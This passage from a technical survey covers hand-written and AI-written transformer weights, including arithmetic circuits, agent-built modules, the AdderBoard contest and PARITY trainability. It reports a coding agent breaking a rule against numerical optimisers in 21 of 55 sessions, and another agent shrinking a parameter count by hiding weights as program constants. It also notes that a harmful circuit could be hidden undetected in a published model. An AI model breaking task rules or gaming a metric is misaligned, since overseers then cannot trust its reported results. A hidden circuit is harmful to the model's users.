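The experiments show how much the loss matters, which can't be worked out from the bound. In Granite, clearing directions chosen from the eigenvectors left the arithmetic circuit 97.5 per cent accurate but ruined the model's ability to predict text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 14.3 to 1,743. Further training might repair such damage, but Sah's method doesn't allow it.

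Adding width avoids the loss. The circuit gets $K$ new coordinates, and every weight between the old and new coordinates is zero. The two parts still interact through RMSNorm, which now averages the squares over $d+K$ coordinates instead of $d$. Multiplying the gains of the old coordinates by $\sqrt{d/(d+K)}$ corrects for this. The factor is 0.83 for Granite and 0.71 for Qwen. The circuit's values still add a little to the average, but the relative change in the normalized old coordinates is at most about half the ratio of the circuit's squared length to that of the original stream. Without the correction, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, was 57.5 per cent instead of 76.7 for Granite, and 38.5 instead of 92.7 for Qwen.

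The new matrices are almost entirely zeros. Granite's circuit has 1.33 million nonzero weights, but storing the enlarged matrices in full raises the parameter count from 3.66 to 7.23 billion. A separate program that stores only the nonzero weights needs 7.9 GiB of graphics memory, compared with 6.8 GiB for the original model.

### Arithmetic accuracy and 32-bit precision

The circuits add, subtract and multiply signed whole numbers of up to six digits, provided the two factors in a multiplication have at most seven digits between them. When the text reaches an equals sign, the circuit raises the scores of the correct number tokens, and it switches off after the last one. Sah tested it on 1,200 new problems:

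| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.7% | 47.3% |
| Tokens written by the circuit, 16-bit | 99.2% | 100% |
| Tokens written by the circuit, 32-bit | 100% | 100% |
| First whole number in the finished output, 16-bit | 97.1% | 99.5% |

The finished output differs from the circuit's tokens mostly because the model keeps writing after the circuit switches off. For "10+ -8=", Qwen's circuit correctly wrote 2 and switched off, but the original weights then added a 0, making the answer 20. This rarely happens when the problem is part of a sentence.

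The 16-bit errors in Granite come from carries. The thresholds lie halfway between whole numbers, at 9.5, 19.5 and so on, so an error below 0.5 is harmless. Sah proves that the error in 32-bit arithmetic stays below 0.15 for values up to 81. In bfloat16, the worst-case bound is 1.43, and the guarantee holds only for values up to 28. A wrong carry changed the answer to $-348\times29$ from $-10{,}092$ to $-9{,}082$. Running the circuit in 32 bits fixes such errors, and the rest of the model can stay in 16 bits. These errors don't occur in Qwen, even in 16 bits, because its tokenizer makes each digit a separate token, while Granite's puts up to three digits in one token.

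Division is more sensitive to numerical precision. In a simulation with 10,000 pairs of numbers, an eight-layer division circuit was always right in 32-bit precision but only 56 per cent accurate in bfloat16.

More precision doesn't help when $\lambda$ leaves the range of the grid. If a prompt has no start token, the vector at the first position can be extremely long, which makes $\lambda$ very small. On 32 short prompts of this kind, such as "999+1=", Granite got 23 right in both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. In a failure that Sah traced, the signal for the length of the first number fell below its threshold and the circuit never switched on.

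For comparison, Sah fine-tuned both models on 12,800 arithmetic examples with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Granite then scored 42.2 per cent and Qwen 61.7 per cent, and neither could continue a sentence properly after the answer, whereas the models with circuits did so in 98 to 100 per cent of cases. This is probably a weak baseline, because the training lasted only 400 steps. It may not have helped Qwen at all, since the original model scored between 47 and 74 per cent on different samples of problems.

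### Effects on ordinary language tasks

Across 4,392 questions on mathematics, science, logic and medicine, accuracy rose from 56.5 to 56.9 per cent for Granite and from 66.1 to 66.4 per cent for Qwen. Sah had fixed the questions and the acceptable losses in advance, and both models passed every test. Neither circuit switched on for any of the 10,400 passages and near-miss prompts outside its domain. However, when the original and modified versions of each model continued 80 prompts for 48 tokens, their texts matched for only half of the prompts with Granite and 78 per cent with Qwen.

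An earlier version for Granite did much more harm. It wrote every answer one digit at a time, and accuracy on 60 school mathematics problems fell from 68 to 37 per cent. The circuit's results were correct in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong. But Granite's input rarely contains numbers split into single digits, and the model miscopied them, writing 6 followed by 4 as "6.4", or 2 followed by 5 as "225". The original Granite made the same kinds of mistakes when Sah fed it numbers split in this way. Writing the answers in Granite's usual chunks restored its accuracy to 70 per cent.

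A circuit that stays inactive on ordinary text also creates a security risk. Sah warns that someone could hide a harmful circuit in a published model and that standard benchmarks would not reveal it. Inspecting the weights might reveal it, because the matrices would have unusual dimensions and large blocks of zeros.

### Modules written by an AI agent

Rivadeneira Quintero had Anthropic's Claude Code modify two pretrained models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it, by adding attention heads and hidden units inside their existing layers. In each session, the agent could run the model at most 50 times, on up to 512 prompts each time, and it never saw the test problems. In other work, AI agents have written small networks from scratch.

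Of the 9,247 groups of new parts in the final modules, 9,211 have a gate that is zero unless the prompt matches the task's format, so these groups add nothing to the stream on other prompts. The modules also never clear a direction of the stream, so the lower bound on lost information doesn't apply. Together, these two properties let the modules work without extra width. Standard layers have no such gates, so the modified models need their own program code, which also runs some of the new parts in 64-bit arithmetic.

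The addition experiments also used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but all ten sessions produced modules that solved every test problem, up to 30 digits. The multiplication modules solved every test problem of up to 20 digits, although the agent could run the models only on factors of up to six digits. LoRA training on 25,600 examples reached at most 2.1 per cent accuracy at the lengths where the original models had failed.

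The addition modules are still not exact on every input. A column whose digits sum to 9 passes on any carry it receives, and the modules can track a carry through only a limited number of columns. Depending on the module, five to eight consecutive columns like this can produce a wrong answer. Only about one in 4,000 random pairs of 30-digit numbers has a run of five or more, so a random test can easily miss the problem.

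The agent also wrote modules for six tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. Three of them involve tracking objects as people swap them, like the five cups in an earlier section. Combining modules in one model raised Qwen's overall score from 20.0 to 41.1, compared with about 35 for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family. All of the gain came from the six tasks with modules. On about a million tokens of Wikipedia text, the combined model made exactly the same predictions as the original at the same precision.

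Five of the 50 sessions for multiplication and BIG-Bench Hard reached the 12-hour limit without producing a module, and four of the 45 finished modules had measurable side effects. The modules also depend on the wording of the task. When the test used new sentence patterns, most kept their accuracy, but one fell to 76.8 per cent on a tracking task. On a laptop, three of the five Qwen multiplication modules gave the same wrong answer as the original model on a problem that all five solved on the test machines.

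It is unclear how much the agent invented. For multiplication, object tracking and one other task, its manual described designs that had worked in earlier sessions. For navigation and Boolean expressions, the manual stated only what to compute, but the finished modules scored 100 per cent on new problems in the standard wording. The rules banned fitting weights with numerical optimisers, but in 21 of 55 sessions the agent set some constants with a small numerical search. None of these searches used the answers to task examples.

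### LM²: one trained network inside another

Chawla and Dhiman started with a trained network that predicts children's stories one character at a time. They designed it so that a compiler could reproduce it exactly inside Qwen3.5-0.8B, which uses bfloat16. This format can represent every whole number from $-256$ to 256 but not 257. Every hidden unit of the story model therefore adds up whole numbers and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The compiler builds each threshold from two ReLU units, like the ramps described earlier. If the largest and smallest possible sums differ by at most 511, either this ramp or its mirror image keeps every number within the exact range. The first layer has 24 inputs with weights from $-7$ to 7, so its sums span at most 336. In the next two layers, each unit has at most 500 nonzero weights, all of them 1 or $-1$.

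Sixteen of the inputs are the most recent characters. The other eight come from memories that work like induction heads, each storing which character last followed a given short context.

In LM², "exact" means that the compiled network produces the same characters as a whole-number version of the story model. It did so in every 300-character run, both on its own and after ordinary conversation. This match does not measure the quality of the stories, which lose track of their characters within a few sentences. The story model needs 1.145 bits per character to encode new stories, while a much smaller model without these restrictions needs 0.894.

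LM²'s main benefit is that it needs only one host token per character, compared with about 25,000 for QwenPU, an earlier system that compiled a processor into Qwen and ran the smaller story model on it as a program. The two systems differ in width, depth and the way they run, so this difference is not a measured speed-up. The LM² file takes up 18.1 GB, although the host has only 0.8 billion parameters. Adding the circuit changed one of the host's 16 test continuations. The host also controls when the story model runs, and it wrongly called the model for four of 30 other requests, including a haiku and a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower. Chawla and Dhiman didn't compare LM² with running the story model as a separate program.

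## Written weights compared with trained weights

The arithmetic circuits in the last section beat fine-tuned versions of the same models, but the fine-tuning was brief and served only as a baseline. A fairer comparison requires a serious effort at both writing and training weights for the same task. Researchers and hobbyists have made such comparisons for ten-digit addition, PARITY and simple video games.

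### AdderBoard: the smallest transformer that adds

AdderBoard, a public contest run by Papailiopoulos, asks for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. It began with a single request to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which trained networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters.

A network qualifies if it gets at least 99 per cent of 10,010 sums right. Ten of these are edge cases, such as long chains of carries, and the rest are random. The network must contain self-attention and output the answer one digit at a time, and the program that runs it may not do any of the adding. The score is the number of distinct parameters. A weight that appears in several places counts once, and fixed sines and cosines that encode position do not count.

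The contest keeps separate lists for hand-coded and trained networks. In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded network on these lists had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62, although Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, had already trained a network with 57 parameters. In October, Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, submitted a hand-coded network with 5 parameters, which an AI agent had designed in eight minutes.

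The 5-parameter network reads the digits of the first number, a 0, the digits of the second number and another 0. Both numbers start with the units, and so does the answer. The position code repeats every 11 tokens, so all the digits in one column of the sum have the same code. To write each digit, the network does the following:

1. One head attends to the two digits in the current column, $a$ and $b$. It returns their average, which the network doubles.
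2. Another head attends to the previous column, including the answer digit just written. From this the network gets $(s-o)/3$, where $s$ is the sum of the two input digits in that column and $o$ is the answer digit. If the column produced a carry, $s-o$ is 9 or 10, and otherwise it is 0 or $-1$. A steep sigmoid with its threshold at 1.5 turns the result into a carry $c$ that is very close to 1 or 0.
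3. The output layer scores each possible digit $k$ by

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi}{10}\,(a+b+c-k)\Big).$$

The correct digit gets the highest score. The cosine repeats every 10, so a column total of 13 selects the digit 3 without subtracting 10. For 47 + 85, the units add to 12, and the network outputs 2. To detect a carry, it uses $s-o$, where $s$ is the sum of the column's two digits before any carry and $o$ is the output digit. Here $s-o=12-2=10$, so there is a carry. The tens then give $4+8+1=13$, and the network outputs 3. Now $s-o=12-3=9$, so there is another carry, and the leading digit is 1.

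The five parameters are the angle $2\pi/10$, the doubling factor, the sigmoid's steepness and threshold, and a multiplier that sharpens the attention. Softmax gives a little weight to the wrong columns, but the highest-scoring digit is correct as long as the computed total is off by less than half a digit. Each digit re-enters the network as a token that doesn't carry this error, so errors don't build up.

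### An adder that needs 64-bit numbers

Other hand-coded adders hold the whole sum in a single number. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes one with 36 parameters, which reads and writes numbers in the usual order. One attention head has a score penalty that grows with distance, so its weight on a marker token falls tenfold with each step, giving a power of ten for every place. A gated feed-forward layer multiplies each digit by its power of ten, and a second attention layer averages the products, which gives the sum divided by the number of tokens. The network computes that divisor in the same way and rescales the candidate digits to match.

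Digits already written count as negative, so the running total is always what remains to be written. If $r$ is this remainder in units of the current place, the score of digit $k$ is

$$-\big|\,r-(k+\tfrac12)\,\big|.$$

For $r=3.47$, the digit 3 scores $-0.03$, while 2 and 4 score about $-1$. At the last digit, $r$ is a whole number, so two digits would tie without a correction.

This design fails in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The largest possible sum is 19,999,999,998, and 32-bit arithmetic is exact for whole numbers only up to about 16.8 million. The network therefore runs in 64-bit arithmetic, as does another contestant's 33-parameter entry. The 5-parameter network works on one column at a time, so it never holds the whole sum.

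The designer of the 36-parameter adder doubted that training could find its weights. The output scores are so large that training would probably be unstable, and almost nobody trains in 64-bit precision. The guess is reasonable, but the post reports no training run that tests it.

### Disputes over what counts as a parameter

The 36-parameter design shows how much the score depends on the counting rules. The same post and the file headers of *TinyAdder*, its code, give these counts for the design and its variants:

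| What counts, or what changes | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Every nonzero entry | 95 |
| The same, but direct copies are free and a repeated value counts once | 36 |
| The candidate digits reuse a column of the embedding | 28 |
| Some heads use rotary encodings and others use distance penalties | about 22 |
| The embedding is free as well | about 12 |
| Only distinct values count, and code generates regular sequences | 9 |

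The header of the 9-parameter version admits to pushing the rules.

A similar contest has stricter rules. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers, though it still counts shared weights only once. Ganesan's experience shows why such rules are necessary. After the 5-parameter result, another run of the agent cut the count to one in two and a half minutes by moving four of the weights into the program as constants. When asked about risks for a reviewer, the agent pointed out the problem itself. If constants that act as weights are counted, the network still has 5 parameters. Ganesan lists the earlier hand-coded record as 6 parameters if one accepts a disputed entry and 10 under strict counting.

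Even a strict parameter count leaves out some design choices. The 5-parameter network uses a position code with period 11, which suits ten-digit numbers and adds nothing to the count. Zarechnev's count of 57 parameters excludes ten frozen numbers, eight of them zeros, that encode positions.

### How training reached 57 parameters

Zarechnev's network has one layer, one attention head, five coordinates and two hidden units. All 57 parameters start from random values, but the design came from studying larger trained networks. For instance, the trained digit embeddings lay almost on a circle, so Zarechnev replaced them with a formula that needs only three parameters. The idea of rotating the queries relative to the keys came from a hand-coded entry.

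The choice of training examples strongly affected whether training succeeded. Long chains of carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev raised the setting for carry-heavy examples from 0.3 to 0.8 and then faded them out on a fixed schedule. Before the change, about one random start in ten succeeded with a 75-parameter network. Afterwards, all three starts succeeded with a 74-parameter network. Three starts is a small sample, but the results show that a failed run is weak evidence that a network is too small to add.

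The same happened with an architectural restriction. A 170-parameter network reached only 0.08 per cent accuracy when its attention output was limited to rank 1, but the same limit worked in the 74-parameter network. The smaller network can represent addition under this limit, so the earlier failure came from the larger network's particular combination of design and training.

Zarechnev compared the trained network's 57 parameters with the 36 to 40 in hand-coded networks and attributed the difference to not knowing the solution in advance. The hand-coded record has since fallen to 5 parameters, so the ratio of trained to hand-coded parameters has risen from about 1.4 to 11 without any change in what training can do. The ratio mostly measures how cleverly people and AI agents have designed each kind of network. To isolate the effect of training, someone would have to train the hand-coded architectures.

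### What 10,010 correct sums can prove

Each entry in the contest proves that its architecture can represent addition, but only for the pairs of inputs it adds correctly. There are $10^{20}$ possible pairs. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 random pairs, its true error rate is below 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which still allows errors on up to $3\times10^{16}$ pairs.

The errors could also fall on inputs that random tests rarely include, such as sums with long carries, which some of Rivadeneira Quintero's addition modules get wrong. A ten-digit adder that failed whenever a carry passed through five or more columns would still get all 10,000 random sums right four times out of five. The ten edge cases make this flaw much easier to catch, but they can't cover every possible flaw. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*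 (2026) studies this problem in general and includes experiments with trained networks that add binary numbers.

Hand-coded networks are easier to prove correct because their mechanism is known. In the 5-parameter adder, each new digit depends on only five earlier digits, apart from a slight leak of attention to other columns. A proof would have to bound that leak and check at most 100,000 cases. Ganesan reports only tests, all of which the network passed. A trained network might allow a similar proof, but someone would first have to work out how it adds.

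### PARITY: known weights that training misses

Addition becomes easier when the network writes the units digit first, because each answer digit then depends on only a few earlier tokens. Computing PARITY in a single pass has no such shortcut, because every bit affects the answer.

Chiang and Cholak, who wrote the two-layer PARITY network given in full earlier, also tried to train a transformer on PARITY. They gave it the same number of layers and heads and the same position codes as their handwritten network. It failed to learn the task, and so did transformers with many other settings.

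To see why their solution is hard to find, they varied the weight that copies the proportion of ones, $k/n$, into the residual stream. Their network marks position $k$ and then checks whether $k$ is odd or even. If the weight is $1+\delta$ instead of 1, the mark moves to $(1+\delta)k$. When this falls between two positions, the network splits the mark between them.

For a string with 50 ones, raising the weight by 1 per cent splits the mark about equally between positions 50 and 51, so the output barely favours either answer. Raising it by 2 per cent puts the whole mark on position 51, which gives the wrong answer, and raising it by 4 per cent puts the mark on position 52, which gives the right answer again. The loss therefore rises and falls rapidly as the weight changes, and gradient descent can reach the correct value only if it starts very close to it. With more ones, it must start even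 closer.

This explains why training would miss one particular solution. Hahn and Rofin, in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, gave an argument in 2024 that covers other solutions as well. It uses the average sensitivity of a function, which is the number of bits whose flip changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. At $n=101$ the values are:

| Task | Average sensitivity |
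|---|---|
| FIRST (does the string begin with a 1?) | 1 |
| MAJORITY | about 8 |
| PARITY | 101 |

Hahn's earlier bound shows that flipping one bit of a long string usually changes a transformer's final vector only slightly. To turn such small changes into different answers for every bit, the transformer needs either very large weights or layer normalisation that divides by a very small number. The second option works only if the weights are precisely balanced. A small random change to all of them usually upsets that balance and makes the network much less sensitive to single-bit flips. PARITY is as sensitive as a function can be, since flipping any bit changes its value, so the altered network can no longer be close to it.

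Hahn and Rofin conclude that, with bounded weights, solutions for PARITY become isolated points as strings get longer. Even a very small random change to the weights has an effect on the output that does not vanish as strings get longer. When they trained transformers on strings of increasing length, the loss around the solutions grew steeper with length for PARITY, but its steepness changed little for MAJORITY.

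The theorem describes the region around a solution, not the path that training takes, so it doesn't prove that gradient descent must fail. It also implies little about short strings, and the transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained did learn PARITY for up to 20 bits. On long strings, the failure may be partly due to a limit on what transformers can represent, since a bounded transformer with fixed weights and a positive $\varepsilon$ can't achieve the fixed margin that Kövér and colleagues require.

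### Networks written by language models

Large language models can now write weights as well. Takehi and colleagues at MIT named this "weight-space programming" in a blog post on 2 November 2026. In their best-known experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout. It did so in a single reply, without running any code. The network scored 517, while one of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning.

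Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They also asked for networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game. These averaged 515, so Astra had not simply reproduced a published network. However, they think the trained network was a weak baseline. Another group had reached 679 on miniature Breakout with well-tuned PPO, although possibly under different conditions. The gap between the written network's 517 and the trained network's 25 therefore doesn't show that training can't find a good player.

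The written network is quite unlike a trained one. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer are used. Those six compute where the ball will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Two language models independently translated the network back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

Goworek and colleagues therefore see this as a way of compiling programs. To test it on a task without an obvious program, they asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Astra's networks averaged 50 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82 per cent, and training a network of the same shape gives 97 per cent.

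Takehi and colleagues also reported that Astra fixed a failing car controller in one reply by changing 3.5 per cent of its weights, according to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), which applies the method to a real tractor. Such repairs may not be reliable yet. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, fixing and writing weights, finds that models can write working controllers from scratch but lack the precision for repairs.

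### Thirteen algorithms in small transformers

Unlike the Breakout networks, the networks in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) have attention. Language models wrote these transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication, sorting and edit distance. An agent starts with a three-layer transformer, sets its weights in code and sees its accuracy on 200 examples. It then revises the weights or the architecture, for 30 to 50 rounds. The agent may not use any training, and a separate agent checks for violations afterwards.

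All 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model, reached 100 per cent accuracy on 2,000 new examples. Most of the effort then went into making the networks smaller. The smallest networks in each run with a perfect score on the 200 visible examples had a median size of 166 parameters. Two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, were about as accurate, but their median sizes were 41,600 and 100,000 parameters.

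A perfect score on 2,000 examples has the same weakness as one on 10,010 sums, and Mehta and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee the right output for every input. Knowing the algorithm can help here too. Their network for the greatest common divisor repeatedly replaces the pair $(A,B)$ with

$$\big(|A-B|,\ \min(A,B)\big),$$

which leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged. The block that does this has three ReLU units, and the network repeats it 1,000 times. Three units are enough because

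$$|A-B|=\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B)+\mathrm{ReLU}(B-A),\qquad \min(A,B)=\mathrm{ReLU}(A)-\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B).$$

The tests use numbers of up to three digits, and we can prove that 1,000 repetitions are enough for all of them. After the first step, the two numbers add up to the larger original number, which is at most 999. While both are positive, each further step lowers the total by at least 1, so one of them reaches zero within 998 more steps. At most one further step then puts the answer in first place. The process takes exactly 1,000 steps for 999 and 1, but 1,001 steps for 1,000 and 1, so the network would stop too early on the second pair. A complete proof would also have to cover the parts that read and write the digits.

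Mehta and colleagues also checked whether people could understand the networks. A language model described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description and the task. All the rebuilt networks for the algorithmic tasks were also fully accurate. The study did not try to train networks of the same shape, so it shows that small solutions exist and that a language model can find them, but not whether training would find them.

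### Written and learned weights in the same network

Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, made that comparison, although with a recurrent convolutional network instead of a transformer. The tests used 20 unpublished games, so the models could not have seen strategies for them. Each model received a game's source code with about half the levels removed. It then had to produce weights for a fixed network with 57,289 parameters, a network of its own design, or a Python program. After each attempt, the model could see its results and try again, up to three times. The table gives results for the four strongest models, with some rows for trained networks:

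| Player | Episodes solved on held-out levels |
|---|---|
| Python program | 97–100% |
| Network designed and written by the model | 68–90% |
| Fixed network, weights written by the model | 33–56% |
| Fixed network, weights learned from the visible levels | at most 11% |
| Fixed network, weights learned from all levels, including the held-out ones | 90% |
| Networks designed by GPT-6 Astra, trained from random weights | 1% |

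The fixed network can represent a solution that scores higher than 56 per cent. Training on the held-out levels themselves raised its success to 90 per cent, so better weights exist for those episodes, but the language models failed to write them, just as training fails to find weights for PARITY. The trained weights, however, depended on how the games looked. New colours reduced their success to 26 per cent but did not reduce the success of Astra's written weights.

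The language models read the rules of each game, while the trained networks saw only a few levels, so the gap between 56 and 11 per cent doesn't show that writing weights is better than learning them. Lehmann describes the result as a comparison of information.

The comparison with programs is fairer, because the same model wrote both the programs and the weights from the same source code. The programs did better in 76 of 80 pairings of a model and a game. When models could design their own networks, most of the gap disappeared, but the networks were close to programs. About 93 per cent of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90 per cent of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Python programs under the same limits on loops and computation solved 91 per cent of episodes, compared with 79 per cent for these networks.

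One reason to want a network instead of a program is that training might improve it. Lehmann tried this with PPO on six of the games, and success on held-out levels fell from 50 to 1 per cent. The written weights were so fragile that random noise one ten-millionth of the typical weight size cut success from 51 to 31 per cent. Most of this damage came from changing weights that should be exactly zero. PPO's first saved update changed the weights about a thousand times as much as this noise did.

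When Lehmann asked for weights that could withstand noise, two of three models produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise. PPO still ruined them, because its first update to these networks was 10 to 100 times larger. Training with small steps preserved more, but the networks still ended at 22 to 25 per cent, about half their starting level. This evidence is limited because the written weights worked well in only three or four of the six games, and another training method might succeed. The reverse order worked better. When Lehmann asked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to repair networks that reinforcement learning had already trained, they brought them up to the level of the networks they wrote from scratch.
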